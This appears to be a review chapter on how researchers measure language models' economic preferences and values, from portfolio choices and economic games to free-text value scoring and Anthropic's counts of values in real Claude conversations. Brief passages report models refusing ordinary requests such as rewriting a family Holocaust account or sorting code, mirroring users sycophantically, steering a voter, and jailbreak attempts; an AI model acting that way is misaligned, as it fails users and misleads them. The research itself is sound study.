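In an investment choice, researchers can state the risks exactly, so they don't have to estimate the model's beliefs about them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios with a stated average return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

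Economists often assume that people choose according to hidden utilities plus random noise, and they have to infer the utilities from the choices. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's rule for picking the next token has the same mathematical form. The scores that the network gives to the tokens "A" and "B" before it converts them to probabilities correspond to the utilities. Researchers can read these scores directly in open models, so one run shows both the direction and strength of a preference. For closed models, they usually have to estimate the strength from repeated choices.

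The study also includes tests that go beyond ranking. One offers the same portfolio under both letters, so the model should give each letter a probability of 50%. Another adds a third portfolio worse than the first two, which should not change the odds between them. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The table shows results for five of the models, with 1 as a perfect score.

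| Model | Transitive choices | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

All 12 models also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever the researchers offered one. A test of transitivity alone would therefore make nearly all of them look like ideal choosers. But GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means it gave one of two identical portfolios a probability of more than 99%. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic effect when the options are the same. This supports the view of Mazeika and colleagues that the letters labeling the options affect a model's choice mainly when it is nearly indifferent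 between them.

The results for the third option are more troubling. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that adding an option no sensible investor would pick changed the odds of choosing one of the first two portfolios over the other by a factor of about 15. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but their strength depended on which options were offered. This is a problem for any method that interprets the gaps between utilities. It also means that utilities estimated from pairwise choices may not predict choices from a longer list.

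Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk with this formula:

value = average return − *β* × (standard deviation² + average return²)

A positive *β* means that the model avoids risk. All 12 models had a positive *β*, from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. For a model with a *β* of 0.003, their values are about 4.6 and 7.0, so it picks the riskier one. For a model with a *β* of 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1.0, so it picks the safer one. *β* also predicts what each model would do with portfolios it has not seen, whereas a ranking would record only that the two models disagree.

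The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on choices that matched a chosen *β*. This produced one version that was nearly indifferent to risk and another that avoided it, so the default attitude to risk is not fixed in this kind of network.

### Fifteen tests and three games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences measured in simple choices predict behaviour when another player is involved. Three open models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) took 15 choice tests. Five were new and ten were established, including allocation tasks like the one by Murphy and colleagues. In some tests the model decided how to split money with another person, and in others whether to give up money for an environmental benefit.

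Because every option has consequences for the model's own payoff (*X*), the other person's payoff (*Y*) and the environment (*E*), the researchers could fit one utility function to all 15 tests. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, it is:

U = *m*[(1 − *s*)*X* + *sY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*

Here *m* is the weight on money, *s* is the share of that weight given to the other person, *q* is the dislike of inequality and *v* is the weight on the environment.

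They estimated decision errors at the same time. The model picks options with higher utility more often, but with some probability, *ε*, it picks at random:

P(option) = (1 − *ε*) × e^(*k*U) / Σ e^(*k*U) + *ε*/*n*

The number *k* measures how closely choices follow utility, and *n* is the number of options. Suppose a model picks the better of two options 84% of the time. It may have a weak preference, or it may have a stronger one and answer at random in one case out of ten. A plain ranking of the options would be the same either way, but raising the stakes helps to distinguish the two explanations. A model with only a weak preference will eventually pick the better option almost every time, while one that sometimes answers at random will never exceed 95%.

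The researchers then had the models play three games with a scripted partner and told them the rule the partner followed. In a public goods game, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the second game, the players try to prevent a shared loss, and in the third, they harvest a resource that can run out.

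The choice tests and the games produced different estimates of the same models' preferences. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's (*s* near 0.5), and a high weight to the environment. In the games, *s* was close to zero and the environmental weights were lower. Suppose contributing a token lowers the model's payoff by 0.4 and raises its partner's by 0.8, with no effect on the environment and no concern about inequality. The model should contribute if *s* is 0.5, because doing so raises its utility, but keep the token if *s* is zero.

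Abels and colleagues found that models earned more for themselves than the choice tests predicted, even in the final round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan. In earlier rounds, poor planning might explain selfish-looking choices, because a model could overlook what its partner will do next. Unlike the choice tests, preferences and decision errors estimated in one game usually predicted choices in another game well.

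One possible explanation is that the models recognise the type of task. Many texts about economic games describe players who try to earn as much as possible, so a model may imitate such a player in a game and a generous person when asked a simple question about sharing. The study can't rule this out because it used only one description of each game. The researchers also acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision errors, and that a different utility function could change the estimates.

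Giving the models explicit priorities did not remove the differences between settings. When the researchers instructed the models to care only about the environment, which corresponds to *v* = 1, the average estimate was 0.95 in the choice tests, 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, and only 0.42 in the game about harvesting a resource.

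## Scoring the values in a model's free-text answers

Chatbots usually respond to requests for advice with several paragraphs rather than a choice between two options. The model can raise considerations that no test designer listed, or answer that the decision depends on the circumstances. Studying these answers avoids the problems with forced choices and option labels, but researchers must then convert the text into numerical scores, usually with a second language model. This approach assumes that a text expresses a value if a competent reader would find support for that value in it.

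### From questionnaire items to requests for advice

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) built *ValueBench* from items in 44 questionnaires, covering 453 values and traits, but let the tested models answer in free text. They had a language model rewrite each item as a request for advice. For example, an item about enjoying a structured life might become "Should I keep a clear structure in my daily life?" GPT-4 Turbo then rated how far the tested model's answer leaned towards "yes", from 0 to 10. If an item was worded against the value, the researchers subtracted its rating from 10. They then averaged the ratings for each value.

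On the PVQ-40 items, all six tested models scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism, and much lower on power. This resembles the profile that rating scales usually produce. But a model's advice sometimes contradicted its own rating of the same item. When Ren and colleagues checked a random sample, human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the relative scores of the answers 80% of the time.

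The method works less well with models that tend to agree with users. Each question still names the value and invites a "yes", so a chatbot that encourages users whatever they propose will score high on nearly every value. The method also can't show whether the model would have raised the value if the question hadn't named it.

### Splitting an answer into perceptions

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* introduced a method that does not need a yes-or-no question. Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) can score any text in which a writer expresses opinions, whether it is a blog or a chatbot's answer. It has three steps:

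1. **Split the text.** A program cuts long texts into segments of about 250 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo then breaks each segment into "perceptions", which are short statements of how the author sees or evaluates something. Each perception should contain one idea and make sense on its own.
2. **Judge each perception.** ValueLlama, a small Llama 3 model that the researchers trained for this task, estimates how likely the perception is to be relevant to a value. It also estimates how likely the perception is to support the value, oppose it or need more context.
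3. **Average the scores.** The score for each value is the mean over all the perceptions that received one.

A perception receives a score only if its probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the judge classifies it as supporting or opposing the value. The score is then:

score = P(support) − P(oppose)

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion that would mean moving away from a sick mother. The model answers: "Your mother's health matters more than a job title. But you earned this promotion, and you should be proud of it. Ask whether you could do the job from home." The table uses invented probabilities to show how GPV might score this answer for two values.

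| Perception | Benevolence | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| A mother's health matters more than a job title | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 | 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.60 |
| An earned promotion is a reason for pride | Not relevant | 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90 |
| It is worth asking to work from home | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| **Average** | **0.93** | **0.15** |

The benevolence score comes from a single sentence, because GPV leaves out irrelevant perceptions instead of counting them as zero. The scores also measure the judge's confidence that the text supports a value, not how strongly the text supports it. If the model had written that the mother's health matters "slightly more" than a job title, the judge's confidence that this supports benevolence might have been just as high.

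### Testing the method on blogs and on 17 models

To check the first step, four graduate students trained in psychology read 88 perceptions from 20 blog segments. They judged about 90% to be accurate, value-related descriptions of the blogger, and 88% to make sense on their own. To check the second step, the researchers tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items for values it had not seen in training. It was right about relevance 90.0% of the time and about support or opposition 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Psychologists write questionnaire items to express one value clearly, so ValueLlama may make more mistakes on ordinary prose.

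The researchers then scored 791 blogs on Schwartz's ten values. Individual perceptions had the same direction (support or opposition) as the blogger's average for that value 86.6% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign of stability. But most bloggers leaned the same way, so assigning every blogger the most common direction for each value would have matched 84.5% of the perceptions, according to the published counts. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method detects lasting differences between people.

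GPV also agreed poorly with an older tool, the Personal Values Dictionary, which counts words associated with each value. When both tools scored the same blogs on Schwartz's four higher-order groups, their scores for the same group correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. The researchers note that the correlations are in the expected direction, but they are so low that the two tools ranked the bloggers almost independently. Most of the disagreement may be due to errors by the dictionary. In one example, it counted the word "money" towards power although the text did not show that the blogger valued power. Comparing GPV's scores with the bloggers' own answers to a values questionnaire would have been a better test.

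The researchers compared GPV with ordinary self-report and with ValueBench on 17 language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. GPT-4o wrote five open questions for each value, most of them dilemmas. In one, a close friend faces unfair criticism at work, and the speaker could lose their job for defending the friend.

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle and predicts that neighbouring values correlate positively and distant ones negatively. The GPV scores mostly fit this pattern. With self-report and ValueBench, nearly all the correlations between values across the 17 models were positive, and centring the scores did not produce the circle.

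The judge, ValueLlama, could itself have produced this pattern, so the result may support the method less strongly than it appears to. ValueLlama learned during training how values relate to one another, and the researchers suggest that this may explain why GPV's results fit the theory better. If the judge tends to count support for benevolence as opposition to power, the circle will appear in its scores whatever the tested models write.

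GPV scores also predicted which of two models was safer 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for ValueBench and 56.7% for self-report. For this test, however, GPV scored the models' answers to prompts from the same collection as the safety benchmark. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the prompts rather than GPV's scoring method.

### Prompts that make values collide

A model's answer to an open question can support several values at once, which makes it hard to see which one takes priority. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, therefore built prompts in which serving one value means giving up some of another. They wanted to find gaps in model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave.

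The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, one of three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3) wrote a user request that brought the two values into conflict. The researchers then created two more versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one value or the other. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 requests. In one request, a user has 30 minutes before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

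Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Asking a judge directly for a number often gives inconsistent results, so the researchers split the scoring into two stages. Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). For the value "task adherence", answers to the cloud request might range from declining to write the paragraph, to writing it with caveats, to promising the savings outright. The researchers then used these descriptions to score all 12 answers.

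They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and taking the larger one:

disagreement = max(SD for value 1, SD for value 2)

A standard deviation of 1.5 or more across the models' scores counted as high. Six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 give exactly 1.5, while eleven scoring 5 and one scoring 0 give only about 1.4. The measure therefore mostly identifies requests that divide the models into groups, and can miss requests on which only one model differs from the rest.

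Of about 300,000 sufficiently varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. To find out how the answers differed, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus list the values that each answer expressed more than the others did, then grouped these values into 26 categories. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. The company mattered less for some values, such as business effectiveness, which some models expressed 4.5 times as often as others, with no clear division between companies.

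A separate analysis defined outliers as answers that scored at least four points away from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most, for opposite reasons. Grok 4 told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not simply give a student the code for a sorting assignment. The size of a disagreement therefore does not show which model is behaving badly.

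Disagreement between models did help to locate problems in OpenAI's published specification. The researchers had three models check whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. The checkers flagged all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. In some of these cases, rules in the specification conflicted. For instance, one rule requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict information that could cause harm.

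### Ten recent models in Schwartz's conflicts

Pairs drawn at random from thousands of values may not conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 12 pairs from opposite sides of the value circle, such as power and universalism. It uses three scenarios for each pair, set in public, professional and personal life. In one, an athlete close to a world record sees a rival collapse and has to choose between stopping to help and setting the record.

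The researchers used GPT-4o to write five detailed versions of each scenario. They then varied the prompt, for example by assigning the model a role or demanding an immediate decision. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and collected 1,440 responses to the conflicts and 40 answers to the PVQ from each.

GPT-4o scored each response to a conflict between two values on two scales for each value. Similarity (1 to 6) measures how much the writer of the response resembles someone who lives by the value. Valence (−2 to +2) measures whether the text defends or criticises the value. For example, a model might advise an employee to follow a company rule for now while calling the rule harmful, which could receive a high similarity score for conformity but a negative valence.

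The researchers centred the similarity scores and compared the results from the conflicts with those from the PVQ. Tradition, self-direction and benevolence ranked 0.64 to 0.78 points higher on average in the conflicts than on the PVQ. Conformity ranked 0.99 points lower, and universalism and power also fell. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that models express broad ideals in the abstract but more practical priorities in concrete situations.

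The materials may explain some of this difference. Under the PVQ prompt, each model had to compare a described person's values with the guidelines it was trained to follow. The tradition items include being devout and accepting one's portion in life, which few chatbot guidelines recommend. Tradition could therefore rise in the conflict scenarios simply because they involve customs that are easier to defend.

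Other changes to the prompt also affected the scores. When the prompt required an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, security rose by 0.58 and tradition fell by 0.54, reversing most of its earlier gain. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, assigning the model the role of someone who favoured the value raised the similarity score, and assigning the opposing role lowered it.

The researchers also asked the models to discuss the downsides of each value. Every model then expressed negative valence toward six of the ten values, which is unsurprising because the prompt invited criticism. The results for universalism and self-direction are more informative, because both values stayed at or above zero in all ten models, with averages of 0.79 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for the benefits of each value instead, power and conformity still averaged just below zero.

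### Searching for questions that divide the models

Even a real conflict between values may not distinguish models that have all learned the same cautious answer. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *AdAEM*, therefore automated the search for questions on which models express different values. They score a question by comparing the distribution of values in each model's answers with the average distribution across models. In a simplified form that weights the models equally, the score is:

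informativeness = average of KL(one model's values ‖ all models' average)

The score is 0 if two models always express security, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if one always expresses security and the other always expresses self-direction. A second term gives higher scores to questions whose wording expresses different values from the answers, so that a model does not score simply by echoing the question.

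The search started with 1,535 general topics and ran for 1,500 rounds. In each round, the program picked the topic with the highest value of:

average informativeness so far + √(2 ln 1500 / number of rounds spent on the topic)

The second part of the formula adds more to the scores of topics the program has explored less. A topic with an average of 0.6 after 100 rounds scores 0.98, while one with an average of 0.5 after four rounds scores 2.41, so the program explores the second topic next.

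Language models then wrote three new questions on the chosen topic, and the program refined each one by alternating between two steps. In the first, it kept the question fixed and selected answers that clearly expressed a value and differed from other models' answers. In the second, it kept those answers fixed and rewrote the question so that they still fitted but other models would be unlikely to give them. Four cheaper models took part in the refinement, and a panel of nine scored the results. The search produced 12,310 questions. One, generated with GPT-4o, asks whether a protest in Germany against arms shipments to Ukraine was justified.

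To score an answer, Duan and colleagues extract its reasons and label the values behind them. They ignore whether the model supports or opposes the proposal, because they consider the reasons more revealing than the model's position. A value counts once per answer, however many reasons express it. The final score is a win rate against the other models, so adding or removing a model can change every model's score.

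To validate the scores, the researchers instructed o3-mini to favour particular values. The scores of the targeted values rose by 31%, and those of opposing values fell by 58%. This test shows that the method can detect a large change in what a model writes, but it doesn't show that the method can measure the smaller differences between uninstructed models.

Selecting questions in this way also exaggerates how much models differ. Suppose two chatbots express the same values on 95 of 100 ordinary questions. A search that keeps only the other five will make them look very different. Those five questions are useful to someone choosing between the two, but most users would rarely notice the difference.

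### How reliable the judges are

Even an accurate judge can make many mistakes when it checks each text against ten values. Suppose a perception concerns two of the ten, and the judge is right about relevance 90% of the time. On average, it will identify 1.8 of the two relevant values but also mark 0.8 of the eight irrelevant ones as relevant, so nearly a third of the values it reports will be wrong. Averaging over many answers would not remove consistent mistakes, such as interpreting every mention of a rule as support for conformity.

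Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring only the two values in each conflict. They also compared GPT-4o's ratings of 150 responses with those of three data science undergraduates. GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 for similarity and 0.74 for valence, while the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.76 on both scales.

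These figures are encouraging, but a correlation stays the same even if the judge rates everything one point too high. GPT-4o also agreed slightly more with another model, Qwen3.6-plus (0.80 for similarity), than with the students, perhaps because the two models make some of the same mistakes.

Judges agree less when the standard is open to interpretation. In Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' study, the three models checking compliance with OpenAI's specification had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, compared with about 36% for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini rated this acceptable on the grounds that the specification lets a model push back in the user's interest. Claude rated it a violation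 on the grounds that users may have their own material transformed. People might disagree about this too, so the low kappa does not show that the models judged poorly.

Value labels can be just as ambiguous. In an Alignment Forum post reanalysing this study's data, Tim gives the example of a volunteer on a police case who asked how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and recommended the police cybercrime unit, so that the evidence would be admissible in court. The answer scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice", but a reader who thinks justice depends on proper procedure might have given it a 5.

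The same model often has several roles in these studies, which makes errors harder to detect. In the study of Schwartz's conflicts, GPT-4o both wrote the detailed scenarios and judged the answers. In the earlier study, Claude 4 Opus wrote some of the requests and all of the scoring guides, and was also one of the 12 tested models. Repeating the scoring with a judge from another company would show how much the results depend on this overlap in roles.

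### Mentioning a value and acting on it

Even with a perfect judge, GPV scores may not reflect what an answer recommends. Suppose the answer about the promotion had ended with "On balance, take the job", and GPV had scored this sentence 0.90 for achievement and irrelevant to benevolence. The achievement score would rise only from 0.15 to 0.40, and benevolence would stay at 0.93. AdAEM has a similar problem because an answer that lists reasons on both sides gets credit for the values behind all of them. The 0-to-6 scale has less of this problem because it classifies the answer as a whole.

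Tim tested whether scores on that scale predict what models do elsewhere. He treated each of 43,960 requests as a contest between two values and ranked each model's values with a method similar to Elo ratings. The rankings predicted the winning value in requests not used to fit them 88.1% of the time for Grok 4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models therefore have a much more consistent order of values than others.

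In longer conversations with an automated auditor about 20 pairs of values, most of the four models tested also tended to favour the value their ranking predicted. However, Tim chose pairs with large predicted differences, and models for which the rankings had already worked fairly well.

In the last test, on refusals, Tim wrote ten borderline requests, such as one for reasons women are terrible drivers, and had Claude write more. He then reworded them to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. If those values guided the model's decisions, the rewording should have made it more willing to comply, but overall it had no effect. Grok 4 did comply more often with the reworded requests that Claude had written, though this could be due to chance. Tim suggests that training may have given models firm rules about refusals that override their other values.

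## Counting the values a model expresses in real conversations

Researchers or other models wrote the requests in the free-text studies, so those requests may not resemble what people usually ask. Anthropic has twice avoided this problem by labelling the values in hundreds of thousands of conversations between users and its model, Claude.

Both studies treat a value as a consideration that appears in a response, such as accuracy or kindness. They describe a model's values by the share of its conversations in which each consideration appears. This assumes that the considerations a model expresses in actual use are its values, whether the user or the model raised them.

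### How *Values in the Wild* counted values

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations that free and Pro users had on Claude.ai during one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of them.

The researchers first removed conversations in which values would hardly matter. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate, on a four-level scale, how much subjective judgement each conversation required. Asking for the capital of France is at the lowest level, debugging a function at the second, planning two weeks in Italy at the third and deciding whether to change careers at the highest. They kept the top two levels, which contained 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the original set.

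Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values in the assistant's messages, using one to four words for each, or answered "none". It looked for user values the assistant supported, considerations the assistant introduced, and values implied by how the assistant redirected a request. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Separate prompts recorded the task, the values the user had stated outright, and whether the assistant supported or resisted them.

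No human read the conversations. The labelling models left out private information, and the system dropped any label that occurred in only one or a few conversations. The remaining labels went through a final check for private details.

This produced 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four per conversation. A program converted each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped labels with similar numbers. A language model then proposed a description for each group. Repeating the process gave 266 groups, then 26, then five. The researchers reviewed every group and rewrote unclear names. Practical values made up 31.4% of the values recorded, epistemic values (those concerning knowledge) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%.

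Six people checked the labels on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 79 of them (98.8%). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers judged labels they could already see instead of writing their own, and the researchers did not measure how well the reviewers agreed. The reviewers also found it hard to separate Claude's values from those in text it wrote on request. For instance, if a user asks for a prayer, the labelling model may record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values.

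The rule for counting a value greatly affects the profile. Huang and colleagues tried their prompts on a public conversation in which a seller wants a shorter title for an artificial cake. The labelling model listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When limited to values the assistant had stated explicitly, it returned "none". Across the Claude conversations, this stricter rule cut helpfulness from 23.4% to 2.5% and professionalism from 22.9% to 0.9%. A high count for helpfulness therefore mostly means that Claude did what users asked.

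### Stable and context-dependent values

Transparency appeared in 17.4% of conversations and was the most stable value across tasks, with a coefficient of variation of 1.23. Its frequency still varied widely, since a coefficient above 1 means that the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

Historical accuracy depended much more on the context, and was especially common when users asked about controversial historical events. Huang and colleagues measured such links with an adjusted residual:

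residual = (*O* − *E*) / √[*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

Here *O* is how often the value and the task occurred together, and *E* is how often they would have if they were unrelated. *p* is the value's overall share, and *q* is the task's. Historical accuracy had a residual of 24.55 for controversial events, above the significance threshold of 4.33.

A residual grows with sample size, so it does not measure how common a value is within a task. Suppose a value and a task each have a share of 1%. If they occur together 60 times instead of the expected 30, the residual is 5.5. In a sample a tenth of the size, six occurrences instead of the expected three would give a residual of only 1.7, although the value is twice as common as expected in both cases.

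### Compressing the labels into four axes

Comparing thousands of values one by one is impractical, so Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had set a subjective task. These covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Each language therefore has equal weight in the results, however many people use it.

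Claude labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and controlled for all three. They then used dimensionality reduction, which finds values that tend to occur together and combines them into a few axes. In a simplified form, a conversation's position on an axis is:

position = Σ weight of value × (label − expected label)

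A value's label is 1 if the value is present in a conversation and 0 if it is absent. Its score is this label minus the expected label, which is the average label in conversations with a similar task, topic and user. For example, if Claude expresses encouragement in 60% of conversations about users' poems, encouragement scores 0.4 in a conversation where it appears and −0.6 in one where it doesn't.

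The table gives some of the values that contribute most to each axis, and the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards each end.

| Axis | First end | Second end | Languages (first end; second end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
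| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

The values Claude expressed differed most between languages on warmth vs. rigor and candor vs. execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often used polite language and humour and affirmed the user's ideas, while in English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian could therefore get different impressions of it. Anthropic does not know how much of this comes from uneven training data and how much from appropriate adaptation to each language's conventions. Unlike the survey comparisons, the study does not test whether Claude's answers in a language resemble the views of its speakers.

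The differences between models were small. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations, and towards deference and brevity by 0.14 each. Opus 4.6 leaned towards rigor by 0.10, deference by 0.09 and brevity by 0.08. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 and depth by 0.23.

The largest of these gaps is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference vs. caution. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. A user who switched models might not notice the difference in one conversation, but it could become noticeable over hundreds.

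Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as leaning furthest towards rigor doesn't fit the figures. The three models have equal shares of the sample, so their positions should average about zero. Since Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is at 0.10 towards rigor, Opus 4.7 should be at only about 0.07 towards rigor, less than Opus 4.6.

### What an axis score loses

An axis score does not show which values produced it. Suppose encouragement has a weight of +1 and accuracy a weight of −1, and each has an expected label of 0.5. A conversation that expresses both values and one that expresses neither would both score zero, but their lists of labels would differ.

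The names of the axes can also mislead, because the values at opposite ends don't always conflict. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, notes that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution. But depth and brevity could occur in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. Some values also contribute to more than one axis. Accommodation is among the main contributors to both deference and brevity, so a model that accommodates users more often will move along both axes.

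The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. Most of the 339 values contribute less than average to any given axis, so a large change in a rare value might barely affect the scores. But in the 2025 study, the researchers found possible jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) through rare labels such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality", which mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30. An average position on four axes would probably have hidden these cases.

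### Whether the profile describes the model or its users

Because users choose the topics, a value's overall frequency depends on two things:

P(value) = Σ P(task) × P(value | task)

Only the second factor describes how the model responds to a task. Suppose "healthy boundaries" appears in 40% of conversations about relationships and nowhere else. If such conversations make up 5% of the total, the value's frequency is 2%. If their share doubles to 10%, the value's frequency doubles to 4%, even though the model has not changed.

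Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing models on similar tasks. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model strongly supported or strongly resisted the user's values.

| Response and task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 15.6% | 10.2% |
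| Strong resistance, all tasks | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, Opus strongly resisted users more than four times as often as Sonnet, but it did so less often than Sonnet in both matched tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus expresses values more strongly even when the task is similar. The figures for support in creative writing fit this conclusion, but the figures for resistance do not. The matching was also coarse, because the two models' users can ask for very different kinds of fiction.

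Users also influence which values a model expresses on a given topic. Claude expressed authenticity in 6.0% of all conversations, but in about 43% of those in which the user had stated it as a value. At least one of the user's values also appeared in Claude's responses in 20.1% of conversations where Claude was supportive, compared with 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues call this mirroring and leave open whether it is appropriate or sycophantic. A user who wants an authentic cover letter should get one, but the count for authenticity is then weak evidence of what Claude would emphasise for someone else.

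The 2026 study addresses these problems more thoroughly by controlling for topic and user values as well as task. Some differences between users remain. For example, people who write in Hindi may differ from those who write in Russian in age, profession or tone, and Anthropic lists such factors as a subject for further work. Controlling for user values could also remove some of the model's own influence. If a warm reply leads a user to express more warmth later in the conversation, the adjustment would attribute part of the model's effect to the user.

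A cleaner test would give several models the same opening messages from real users. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave 12 models identical requests, but a language model had written the requests.

### Refusals and unseen reasoning

In the 2025 study, the researchers counted refusals as strong resistance, which occurred in 3.0% of conversations. Claude was more likely to state its values outright when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted, so these few conversations may show its priorities more clearly. The filter that selected subjective conversations may have removed some refusals, since a dangerous request can have a purely factual answer.

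The labelling model looked for values in the assistant's messages, so it would normally miss a consideration that a model weighed before answering but left out of its reply. For example, two models could give the same careful medical advice, one after considering the patient's welfare and the other after considering legal liability, and receive the same labels. Neither study tests for unstated considerations like these.

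### A developer studying its own model

Anthropic trained the models, selected the data and used Claude to label Claude's conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasised helpfulness. In the 2026 study, some of the conversations Sonnet 4.6 labelled were its own. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for bias between languages by reviewing labels by hand and testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but that it could not rule out some remaining bias.

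Anthropic also points out that the profiles match the models' reputations among users and staff. For example, it described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when it released the model. This is some evidence that the axes measure something real, but it is not an independent check.

Outsiders cannot repeat either study, because they don't have the conversations. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain AI companies release only the usage data they want people to see. Some of these researchers have built a public alternative, the AI Observatory, from 24,521 conversations with 52 models. It is too small to replace company data for counting values. Three-quarters of the values in the 2025 study occurred less than 0.04% of the time, so a typical value would appear fewer than ten times in the collection.

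In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups were free to publish unfavourable findings, but they saw only aggregated results, and Claude still did the labelling. None of the three studies repeated the counts of Claude's values.

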